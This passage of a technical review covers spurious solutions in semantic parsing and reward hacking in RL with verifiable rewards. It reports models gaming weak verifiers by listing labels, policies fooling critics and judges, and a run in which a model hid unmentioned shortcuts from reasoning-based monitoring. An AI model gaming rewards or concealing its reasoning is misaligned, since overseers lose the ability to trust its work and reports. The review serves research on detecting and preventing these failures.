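where the sum runs over the different results t. Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected information gain. With the three groups above, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Either altered table alone splits them into a pair and a single group, which leaves 0.67 bits, and both together leave none. There are 142,506 ways to choose five tables out of 30, few enough for a computer to try them all.

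Pasupat and Liang tested how well this could work on 252 questions for which they had a handwritten program, using that program's outputs as perfect answers. Five well-chosen tables removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Only one group of programs remained for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% when the five tables were chosen at random. For 177 of the questions, they also tested the method with answers from crowd workers, and it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

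Going by the earlier averages, about one in eight consistent programs is correct. Removing 98.3% of the incorrect ones would raise the correct share to roughly 89%, and removing 92.1% would raise it to roughly 63%.

The filter also threw away correct programs. For 11.3% of the questions, no program agreed with the crowd's answers, which made those questions useless for training. For 9%, the answers eliminated the correct group and left only spurious programs, which is more harmful. These must be additional questions, since losing every program includes losing the correct ones. Some workers made mistakes, some read the question differently on an altered table, and some tables made no sense, for instance because a person died before being born. If errors are independent, an error rate of only 4% to 5% per answer is enough for at least one of the five answers to be wrong on about a fifth of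 the questions, which is roughly the share affected here.

Pasupat and Liang also tried keeping programs that disagreed with one of the five answers. They then lost every program for only 3% of questions, but removed only 78% of the spurious programs, which would leave the correct share at around 38%. Their experiments measured only the filter, not how much training on the remaining programs would improve a parser.

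The selection step could be useful for RLVR on code. A developer could run all the accepted programs for a task on many random inputs and ask an expert for the right output only where the programs disagree, because an input on which they all agree can't help tell them apart.

### When a correct program is available

Datasets for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, usually include a correct query for each question. Running that query gives the right answer on any database, so nobody has to be paid to provide it. To choose which databases to use, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, looked for ones that expose small mistakes in a query.

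They first made "neighbours" of each correct query by changing one thing in it. If the query asks for people called Alice aged 34 or over, one neighbour changes "34 or over" to "over 34", another replaces 34 with 33, and another drops the condition on the name. A query had 94 neighbours on average. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database structure, including values from the query and values close to them, such as the ages 34 and 35. A database caught a neighbour if the neighbour and the correct query returned different results on it. They added a database to the test suite only if it caught a neighbour that no earlier database had caught. The suites ended up with 42 databases per query on average and caught more than 99% of the neighbours, compared with 95% for the benchmark's original databases.

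Mistakes by real systems were harder to catch than this difference suggests. Across 21 systems, checking results only on the original databases overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average and 9.0 at worst. On the most complex queries, it overstated accuracy by 11.0 points on average and 17.6 at worst. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that their suites accepted and the benchmark's official metric rejected, and found all 100 correct.

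A full suite may be too slow for training, which has to score a huge number of rollouts. Running the correct queries on it took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. But Zhong and colleagues found that a single database drawn from their random generator would have given the same verdicts on the 21 systems. They suggest using a single database when occasional errors don't matter much, such as in training.

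Zhong and colleagues give two warnings that matter more for training than for evaluation. The first is that someone can always write a query that differs from the correct one only in extreme cases that the suite misses. The 21 systems didn't produce such queries, but they advise checking again once people optimise for the metric, as reinforcement learning does directly. The second is that random data can break rules that hold in real life. In a table of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" should mean the same thing, but a random table may list the lower-scoring team as the winner, and the suite would then reject a sensible query.

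### Letting the candidates vote

Most datasets of questions and answers don't include correct programs to compare candidates against. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, compared the candidates with each other instead. They ran all the consistent programs for a question on worlds from other training examples and treated the most common result on each world as correct. A program's score is the share of worlds on which it gives that result.

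For NLVR, Lee and colleagues used up to 80 images, taken from the sentences with the most similar wording, and dropped programs that scored below 0.8. Table programs needed an extra step because they contain column names from one table. The researchers replaced those names with names of the same type from another table, making the same replacements in every candidate. A program for the team with the most wins might become one for the nation with the most silver medals. The new question doesn't have to be one a person would ask, since the vote needs only a result from each program.

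A vote can succeed even if most of the candidates are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. Suppose three correct programs and seven unrelated wrong ones vote true or false on an image. The wrong ones usually split fairly evenly, so the correct answer gets a majority about 77% of the time. Over many images, the correct programs score higher than the others.

The method improved accuracy slightly. On NLVR, the share of test sentences that the parser got right for all four images rose from 74.0% to 75.2%, and on WikiTableQuestions test accuracy rose from 44.4% to 44.8%. To check the filter, Lee and colleagues labelled the NLVR candidates for 30 sentences by hand. On average, 99.5% of the programs it removed were spurious, but it missed 60% of the spurious ones. Requiring full agreement with the majority would have removed 82% of the spurious programs, but a parser trained with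 that stricter rule did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule removes too many good programs early in training, when the candidates are still poor.

The vote fails when wrong programs agree. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the majority agreed with a program that checks for at least two. The correct program, which checks for exactly two, scored 0.62, below the cutoff. Lee and colleagues got the 75.2% above by weighting each candidate's vote by how well it covered the words of the sentence. Equal votes gave 74.1%. Weighting votes by the parser's own probabilities gave 72.5%, lower than with no filter, probably because spurious programs that the parser already rated as likely outvoted the rest. Majority-vote rewards for language models carry the same risk.

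### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

For some tasks, one can change the input in a way that leaves the answer unchanged. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses this to expose the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which a model lists the labels of the examples instead of finding a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. In a tiny version, `train0` has a red car called `car0` and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car called `car1` and goes west. The model has to write a general rule, such as this one, which says that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

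`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The ordinary verifier runs the model's output and checks whether it labels every train correctly. The output `eastbound(train0).` passes, although it only repeats a label from the question.

In *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, a second verifier runs the same output on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. For example, `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1`, while colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train that no longer exists. Renaming a train can't change its direction, so the original direction labels are still correct and nobody has to relabel the puzzle. The test also works on commercial models because it needs only their final output.

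On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano passed by such shortcuts 368 times. GPT-5 mini did so 83 times at its highest reasoning-effort setting, 32 times at medium and never at the lowest. GPT-5 did so four times. Some of the outputs named individual cars but looked like rules, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. Models trained without RLVR never used these shortcuts. This is weak evidence that RLVR caused them, because the paper relies on a presumption about how OpenAI trained its models, and most of the older models solved almost none of the harder puzzles by any method.

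A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

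This is one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but the gap is large and appears only where the theory predicts. Some rules may be unsound even where the gap is near zero, because renaming catches only solutions that depend on names. An output that lists the colours and loads of each eastbound train would pass this test. So would a rule about red cars when the true rule is about short ones and all the short cars happen to be red. Catching those solutions requires new trains, as in the fictitious worlds, labelled by someone who knows the true rule.

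### The same training with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* made a similar comparison for code, where the reward was weak simply because there were too few tests. The tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ expands this to about 105 automatically generated tests per task. One group of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the MBPP+ tests. Both groups otherwise used the same setup, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight and five random seeds. The author fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before training.

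The runs with weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training, but the two groups did almost equally well on new tasks. On 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, scored with the stronger tests, the models trained with strong tests were 0.20 points ahead. The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin the author had set in advance. Both groups improved on the original model, so ineffective training doesn't explain the similar scores.

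Part of the explanation is that the stronger tests are sometimes wrong too. The study examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and judged 48% of them, more than a thousand, to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the strong ones, so the whole positive update went to those programs.

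Even so, false positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. The study verified 55 wrong programs from the task that was their largest steady source. All 55 were different, and a search for signs of deliberate test-gaming found none.

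Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed the same pattern in training. Harm should be easiest to see on new tasks whose own tests are weak. On those tasks, the Qwen models trained with strong tests did 1.6 points better, but the DeepSeek ones did 1.4 points worse, so there is no consistent sign of damage. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference smaller than 1.5 points. It also covered only short tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

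### Why only one shortcut spread

The outcomes most likely differ because listing labels works on every puzzle, while different weak test suites miss different mistakes. A program that doesn't handle negative numbers might pass on one task and fail on the next. Updates towards such bugs tend to cancel, as do those towards the different misreadings of "yellow hat" in SCONE. Updates towards listing labels instead add up, like those towards naming people by position.

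The shortcuts also differed in how often correct solutions competed with them. On the harder half of the train puzzles, the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo model found a valid rule at most 1% of the time, so listing labels earned far more reward than its average attempt. In the MBPP runs, about half of all programs passed the stronger tests, so many correct programs earned the same reward as a wrong one.

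A third difference is whether the model ever writes the shortcut. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, listing labels had no visible effect until about 250 steps. A small coding model that writes short programs may never try anything as general as recognising the tests and returning their expected outputs. If so, a stronger model could get a worse result from the same weak tests.

The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks from the headline numbers, which measure different things. The puzzle experiment's gap of 3.5 out of 10 is reward that a stricter check would not give, so the comparable figure for code is the 8.37 points, not the 0.20. In the puzzle run, the stricter score stopped rising but did not collapse, and the study doesn't report whether the model got worse at other tasks.

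None of these explanations has been tested directly, because the two studies differ in model, task and verifier. One could train the same model separately on two sets of weak tests that accept equally many wrong programs. One trick would pass throughout the first set, while unrelated bugs would pass in the second. Until then, a developer who finds false positives in an audit should check whether one method accounts for many of them, because one trick that appears on twenty tasks is probably more dangerous than twenty unrelated bugs. Repairing tests is worthwhile either way, since it makes the training reward a more accurate measure of correctness. It may not take long, since 18 of the 250 tasks in the MBPP study accounted for about half of the false positives.

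### Maths problems with different numbers

We can't rerun written reasoning on new inputs as we can a program, but we can change the numbers in a maths problem and have the model solve it again from scratch. The earlier shortcut for "the largest prime less than 10" returns the second largest odd number below the limit. If we replace the 10 with a random whole number from 10 to 100, the shortcut is right for 31 of the 91 possible values, or about a third. A model that really checks for primes is right every time, so it earns much more reward across the variants.

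*AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained models on variants of this kind. A language model reads a problem with its worked solution, replaces the numbers with variables, and writes a short program that computes the answer. The method then changes each number at random, to as much as six times its original value, and runs the program to get the new answer. It keeps a variant only if the program reproduces the original answer from the original numbers and a second language model agrees with the program's answer for the new ones. This last check is meant to catch impossible problems, such as choosing 20 items from a set of 10.

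With about 9,000 training problems, a Qwen maths model's average score over nine tests rose from 56.9% with standard RLVR to 66.6% with variants. The gains were much smaller for a DeepSeek maths model (46.1% to 48.3%) and for Llama 3 (34.4% to 37.8%). These comparisons aren't quite fair, because the variants came from problems already used in an earlier stage of the models' training, while standard RLVR used different ones. A second experiment avoided this by comparing four versions each of 2,250 new problems with 9,000 separate problems. Training on the four-version set still gave higher scores, with 83.4% against 77.8% on problems like those in training and 49.9% against 37.2% on other kinds.

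Lai and colleagues also measured the Qwen model's reasoning separately from its arithmetic by asking it to write programs that solve the problems. Standard RLVR improved the model's answers to altered problems from 77.1% to 81.8% but lowered its success at writing programs from 75.2% to 69.5%, as would be expected if some of the rewarded reasoning was spurious. Training on variants raised both, to 86.1% and 81.0%. The model's accuracy at carrying out a given program improved even more, from 54.9% to 90.8%, so a good part of the overall gain probably came from practice at calculating with unfamiliar numbers.

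The method's main evidence that a generated program is correct is that it gives the right answer for one set of numbers. Spurious programs in semantic parsing pass the same test. For the reflected-point problem, a program that undoes two rounds instead of six would reproduce the original answer. If the variant had five rounds, the program would supply a wrong reference answer, and training would penalise valid reasoning. The second language model should catch some of these errors, but it is given the program as guidance, so it may repeat the mistake. The check is still useful, since average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell from 44.0% to 40.2% without it.

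Variants can also show what earlier training achieved. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, replaced numbers in competition problems with variables and tested models on up to five versions of each. These are some of the results for AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a 2023 American competition:

| Model | Original problems | Variants, average | All variants of a problem right |
|---|---|---|---|
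| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B (trained with RL) | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B (trained with RL) | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 48% of their original score on AMC23 and 73% on AIME 2025. They conclude that some RL methods teach superficial patterns. But any model that sometimes slips will find it harder to get five versions right than one. A model that uses no shortcuts and solves each version 86% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all five only 47% of the time. The average over variants is a fairer comparison with the original score, and it fell much less. The RL-trained models in the table also lost a smaller share of their original scores than their base models did. This suggests that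 the base models depended on remembered answers at least as much as the RL-trained models did, and that RL added some ability that carries over to new numbers.

Another approach is to have the model write a solution that a computer can rerun. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models write their solutions as connected functions, and rewards come from running them. The evaluation, on 400 problems, uses hidden tests and records separately whether the final answer is right and whether it matches the program's result. A solution that just returns a remembered answer could therefore get the answer right but fail the tests. This allows maths solutions to be tested like code, but it checks only the reasoning that the functions carry out, not any explanation around them.

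A variant is easier to make when its answer is easy to compute or check. For routine calculations, a short program can compute the answer. For some harder problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *RLVE* (2025) uses pairs of programs, one that generates new problems at a chosen difficulty and one that checks the answers. Its sudoku checker tests whether a completed grid obeys the rules, so it needs no stored solution.

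Competition problems take more work. Yao and colleagues derived a formula for each answer by hand and varied 86 of 100 problems. They also had to choose the numbers carefully. In one problem, a coefficient had to be a perfect square to keep the answer a whole number. Changing a number in a hard problem can also require a different method, so a model may fail the variant even though its solution to the original was sound. Lai and colleagues say that their approach would need a more sophisticated design for theorem proving, where there may be no number to change and no program that computes the result. If the original problem took an expert weeks to solve, the variant may have no known answer. To find out whether a correct answer to such a problem was more than luck, a developer has to examine the reasoning.

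## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

The question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" doesn't refer to race times, so a person who compares it with the largest-time program can reject the program without seeing another table. Researchers have tried to automate that comparison with a *critic*, a rule or model that scores how well a solution fits its question. Some critics have removed a large share of spurious solutions, but others have badly damaged the model being trained. The outcome depends heavily on how training uses the score.

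### Matching the words of the question

Misra and colleagues noticed that correct programs often share words with the question, and they built a critic from little more than that. For a question x and a program z, its score is

critique(z, x) = match(z, x) + pairs(z, x)

The first term is the fraction of the program's words, excluding keywords such as Select, that also appear in the question. The second counts how many pairs from a list of 40 apply, such as "most" in the question with Max in the program. Misra and colleagues drew the list from common English superlatives and comparatives and did not fit it to the dataset.

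Their method, *policy shaping*, multiplies the probability b(z) that the search would normally give a program by a factor based on this score:

shaped(z) = b(z) exp(η critique(z, x)) / Σ b(z′) exp(η critique(z′, x))

The constant η, which they set to 5, controls how strongly the critic affects the search.

One of their examples is a table of players, sorted by points, with the question "what nation scored the most points". The answer is England, and both of these programs return it:

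| Program | match | pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Nation Where Points is Max | 2/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Select Nation Where Index is Min | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second program takes the first row, which happens to hold the top scorer. The scores differ by 1.5, so the critic multiplies the odds in favour of the correct program by e^7.5, or about 1,800.

The search still ranks candidates first by how closely their results match the annotated answer, and uses the parser's own score and the critic only to break ties. So a program with the wrong result can't outrank one with the right result by copying words from the question.

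With this critic, the parser's top program was spurious for 23 of the 100 training questions that Misra and colleagues examined, down from 53. For the question about teams with more than 21 losses, the parser now wrote `Losses > 21` instead of comparing losses with the value in row 15. Using the critic in the search raised test accuracy by 6.0 points with MAVER and by only 1.3 with MML, and lowered it by 1.2 points with equal weighting.

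Misra and colleagues also tried building the critic into the parser, so that it affected the parser's choices in testing as well as in training. Accuracy on the development set was 39.6% with no critic, 44.1% with the critic in the training search and 37.1% with the critic in the parser. They suspect that such a strong built-in preference kept the parser from generalising. The critic's task is also harder in testing. In the training search it only has to choose among programs that match the known answer about equally well, but in testing no answer is available, so its crude word matching has to help separate right results from wrong ones.

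### Reconstructing the question from the program

A list of 40 pairs can't cover everything that people ask. Cheng and Lapata replaced it with a second neural network, an *inverse parser*, that predicts the question from the program. For the question "who are coca-cola's endorsers", their ordinary parser ranked a program about nutrients above the one about product endorsements. Adding the inverse parser lowered the spurious program's score, because the question is hard to reconstruct from a program about nutrients.

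Their extra objective for each question is

L(x) = E[log p(x | z) − log q(z | x)]

where the parser q proposes programs z and the inverse parser p gives the probability of the original question. The second term keeps the parser from putting all its probability on one program too early. Because an untrained inverse parser gives useless scores, training has three phases. The parser first learns from answers alone, the inverse parser then learns from the parser's programs without influencing them, and only in the last phase does its score affect the parser.

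On two datasets of questions about Freebase, the inverse parser only slightly raised the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete answers. The score rose from 17.30 to 17.33 on GraphQuestions and from 32.4 to 33.1 on Spades. One likely reason for the small gains is that the inverse parser learns from the parser's mistakes. If the parser regularly translates "man in the yellow hat" as `hasShirt(red)`, the inverse parser learns to turn `hasShirt(red)` back into "man in the yellow hat", so the spurious program gets a high score.

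Outside knowledge can break that circle. Cheng and Lapata pretrained the inverse parser on a lexicon that links phrases to database relations, such as "locate in" to Freebase's relation for containment. This added 2.4 points on Spades, more than three times what the inverse parser had added by itself. Pretraining the parser on the lexicon as well brought the scores to 18.22 and 37.6.

Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, used a similar network differently. They start with a list of solutions that all give the right answer, and look for the one that shares the most information with the question x and answer y, given the world w:

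I(x, y; z | w) = H(x, y | w) − H(x, y | w, z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The parser can't change the first term, so it should choose solutions that leave as little uncertainty as possible about the question and answer. Every solution on the list already produces the answer, which leaves only the question to predict. Training repeats two steps:

1. Sample a solution from the list according to the parser's probabilities, and train a *question reconstructor* to recover the question from it.
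2. Find the solution on the list from which the reconstructor gives the question the highest probability, and train the parser on that one.

This is hard EM, except that the reconstructor, not the parser, chooses the solution. The reconstructor can detect differences that word matching would miss. One question requires the year the Battle of Powder River began, and the passage mentions 1876 twice, once for the battle and once for an event during it. A solution that takes 1876 from the mention of the event gives the right answer but is spurious. The reconstructor receives each number with its context, so it can distinguish the two mentions.

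On WikiSQL, a dataset of questions about tables, Shao and colleagues' method reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for hard EM and 86.2% for the same parser trained on annotated queries. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over passages, F1 rose only from 72.35 to 72.92. The benefit was much larger where spurious solutions were plentiful. When trained on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the most candidate queries, about 1,555 each, their parsers produced the annotated query about 46% of the time, compared with less than 14% for parsers trained with hard EM.

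They also tested the reconstructor as a reward, using Cheng and Lapata's objective. They started with a parser already trained with hard EM to an F1 of about 72 on DROP. After 1,000 steps with this objective, F1 had fallen to 36.28, despite efforts to stabilise the training.

This comparison is useful because the critic was a question reconstructor in both cases. When it was used to select from a list of passing solutions, the worst possible result was a spurious one. When it was used as a reward, it could also reinforce solutions that gave wrong answers but made the question easy to reconstruct. The collapse isn't clear evidence of exploitation, though. Shao and colleagues point out that such rewards are unstable and vary a lot between samples, and noise alone can ruin a training run.

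### Learning a reward from held-out questions

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, did put a learned critic into the reward, but with a safeguard. If R(z) is 1 for a passing program and 0 otherwise, their reward is

R′(z) = φ · f(z, x) · R(z)

The vector f contains features of the program, such as its length and how many of its entities match the question, and φ contains their weights. R(z) multiplies the whole expression, so a failing program gets zero reward whatever its features.

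To learn φ, they assumed that a parser trained on spurious programs will do worse on new questions. Each round updates the parser on training questions using the current φ, then adjusts φ in the direction that would have made the updated parser more accurate on held-out questions. The learned weights favoured shorter programs with more matching entities, as weights chosen by a person might have done.

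Adding the whole method to MAPO raised accuracy from 42.9% to 44.1% on WikiTableQuestions and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL. The learned reward accounted for 0.8 points of the gain on WikiTableQuestions and 0.6 points on WikiSQL. A wider search for passing programs also contributed.

The learned reward still left room for improvement in a toy task where agents follow written directions through a maze and earn a reward for reaching the goal. Agarwal and colleagues gave the agents the correct route for each training maze, mixed with spurious routes that reach the goal but ignore the directions. Agents trained with the plain reward reached the goal in 69.8% of test mazes, compared with 74.5% for the learned reward and 92.6% when the spurious routes were removed. All the agents scored about 100% on the training mazes.

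The held-out questions have the same weakness as the training questions because both are scored only on answers. A coincidence that works on one table will usually fail on the next, so the method can learn to give it less weight. But a shortcut that works on most tables, or a habit of naming people by position, would raise held-out accuracy, so the method could give it more weight.

Agarwal and colleagues also left the reward unchanged and used the same features to re-rank the trained parser's programs at test time. Re-ranking lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, or raised it by 0.2 points when the re-ranker also used the parser's probabilities. They explain that a re-ranker has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas the learned reward only has to distinguish between passing programs. The same difference may explain why Misra and colleagues' critic failed inside the parser.

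### Penalising flawed steps in written reasoning

RLVR gives the whole response a single reward, so it treats every step in a solution alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often steps would get the wrong reward in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalized.

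A *process reward model* is a critic for this setting, usually a language model trained on step-by-step judgements to score each step of a solution. General-purpose process reward models are not very good at identifying flawed solutions with correct answers. *FAPO* reports that one with 72 billion parameters caught 91% of these flawed solutions, but about a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound. Many of the critics tested in *FAPO* objected to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

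*FAPO* (flawed-aware policy optimisation) therefore trains its own critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A larger model first marked the earliest error in each flawed solution from a collection with correct answers. The critic then learned to find those errors through reinforcement learning. This task has spurious solutions too, because a critic can correctly guess "flawed" without finding the flaw. The reward for a correct "flawed" verdict therefore shrinks as the step the critic names gets further from the marked one. The trained critic caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed.

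During training, a sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns 0. GRPO then compares each rollout with its group, so the effect of that 0 changes as the policy improves:

| Group of eight | Sound | Flawed but correct | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

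While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, training still reinforces correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, though less than it reinforces sound solutions. Once sound solutions are in the majority, training discourages these flawed solutions. This design follows an experiment in which punishing them as harshly as wrong answers slowed early progress but produced a better final policy. The best time to switch is uncertain. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a heavier penalty and an earlier switch scored 39.6, compared with 36.8 for the default and 32.1 for no penalty.

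The main test trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, *FAPO* | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, *FAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The flawed share, the percentage of correct answers with flawed reasoning, hardly changed on the multiple-choice test, where guessing is easiest. Qwen3-32B both measured this share and labelled the critic's training data, so a flaw it tends to miss could get past both the critic and the evaluation. People checked 20 correct answers per test from each policy and found 15 flawed ones under the ordinary reward and 9 under *FAPO*. These counts also favour *FAPO*, but they are too small to measure the effect. The gain in accuracy is firmer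 evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the reasoning.

Mang and colleagues gave their critic more specific instructions. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a *rubric*, a list of points that a sound solution must establish, whatever method it uses. A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10, using Gemini's scores as examples. Its F1 for detecting flawed solutions was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a similar-sized model that had only a description of common flaws. Writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem, whereas having Gemini score every step of every solution would take about 200.

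They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on final answers and another on rubric scores, for 200 steps each. On AIME 2024, they gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved only if Gemini also accepted the reasoning. The solve rate was 26.7% with answer rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. When only the answer had to be correct, the rates were 57.9% and 83.9%. Gemini was also used to build the critic, which could bias the stricter measure, but human checks found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

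The kinds of flaw changed as well:

| Flaw in solutions with correct answers | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The harmless errors probably increased because the rubric-trained model writes longer derivations, which have more places for errors to occur. Miracle steps are the flaw most closely linked to remembered answers, so their decline suggests that the model relied less on recall, or at least that its recall was less visible in the derivations.

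### The critic becomes a target

Any critic makes mistakes, and training can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 passing rollouts are sound and 40 are flawed, and the critic catches 36 of the 40. Then only 4 of the 64 rollouts that receive full reward are flawed. But if those four share a style of argument that the critic always accepts, that style earns as much reward as sound reasoning, while other flawed styles earn less. Even with Mang and colleagues' critic, 17.6% of the correct answers that received the top score of 10 had flawed reasoning.

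Process reward models have failed this way in training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to set the reward for a whole solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested whether a higher score meant better reasoning. After a policy had trained with GRPO against a process reward model, the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions and scored them again. According to Gupta and Joshi, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of what the policy had learned was to use wording that the reward model scored highly. The reward model was unsafe to train against even though it had earlier withstood attacks that used its gradients to search for inputs with inflated scores.

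A critic can also judge each step accurately and still produce a bad reward. In one experiment, *FAPO* rewarded the policy according to the proportion of steps before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about and to skip the difficult ones. Its accuracy improved at first and then stalled, because the reward had encouraged the gaps in reasoning that the critic was meant to prevent.

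Language models that judge whole answers have failed more dramatically. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In one study, retraining judges on such tricks cut the average number of wrongly accepted outputs in a run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

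Rubrics limit what a judge can reward, but they don't remove the problem. In medical training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric points that the policy hadn't earned rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented that rise, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, which suggests the rubrics left out things that matter. Mang and colleagues saw no such collapse in their 200 steps. However, they warn that because their critic stays fixed while the policy changes, it may come to undervalue valid methods it has never seen.

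### Hiding a shortcut instead of dropping it

Critics of written reasoning have a further weakness, because a language model can change its chain of thought without changing how it reaches the answer. Critics of programs don't have this problem, since a parser can only make its program look right by changing what the computer runs. Penalizing part of a chain of thought can teach the model either to solve the problem properly or to leave that part out.

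Google reported a case of the second kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the unmentioned shortcuts. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

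This was one accidental run, and it penalised shortcuts, not invalid steps in a derivation. A gap in a proof may be harder to hide than an intention to cheat, because a critic can notice a missing step. Still, the incident affects how far to trust the other results. The accuracy gains in *FAPO* and in Mang and colleagues' study can't come from tidier prose alone, because a separate check of the answers confirmed them. But the falls in flawed reasoning could be partly cosmetic, because the only evidence for them is the text that training had optimised.

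### Where to place a critic

Misra and colleagues' word-matching critic was far cruder than a process reward model, and a parser trained only to match words could easily have scored well with wrong programs. But the parser was not rewarded directly for sharing words with the question. The critic only helped choose which programs to train on, and the annotated answer took priority over it. The critic was also fixed, so it could not learn the parser's mistakes as a question reconstructor can. And in a small query language, a program that gives the right answer and names the columns in the question is quite likely to be correct.

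Selection is still optimisation, though, and enough rounds of it can exploit a critic. Suppose 1% of a policy's passing rollouts contain a trick that always gets the critic's top score. A developer keeps the best of every eight passing rollouts, trains on those, and repeats. If the policy reproduces the mix it trained on, the trick appears in 8% of the chosen rollouts after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. A single round of filtering is fairly safe, but many rounds with the same critic amount to using it as a reward. Misra and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data without this happening, probably because their query language allows few such tricks, far fewer than written reasoning does.

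If the critic has to be part of the reward, the answer check should limit the critic's effect. Agarwal and colleagues give no reward to a failing program, and *FAPO* only subtracts from the reward for a correct answer. A policy that completely fools *FAPO*'s critic therefore gets the same rewards as in ordinary RLVR, although its reasoning may have become harder to audit. A process reward model that replaces the answer check has no such limit. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the exploitation they had seen by using their process reward model only when every rollout in a group failed. The policy would otherwise have learned nothing from such a group, and once any rollout passes, the answer check determines the rewards again.

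Mang and colleagues' results don't fit any simple rule, since the policy improved even though rubric scores entirely replaced the answer reward. This may be because their critic had a separate standard for every problem, which makes it harder to find one phrase or habit that raises scores on all of them. Or 200 steps may have been too few to find one. Longer runs with the same critic would show which explanation is right.

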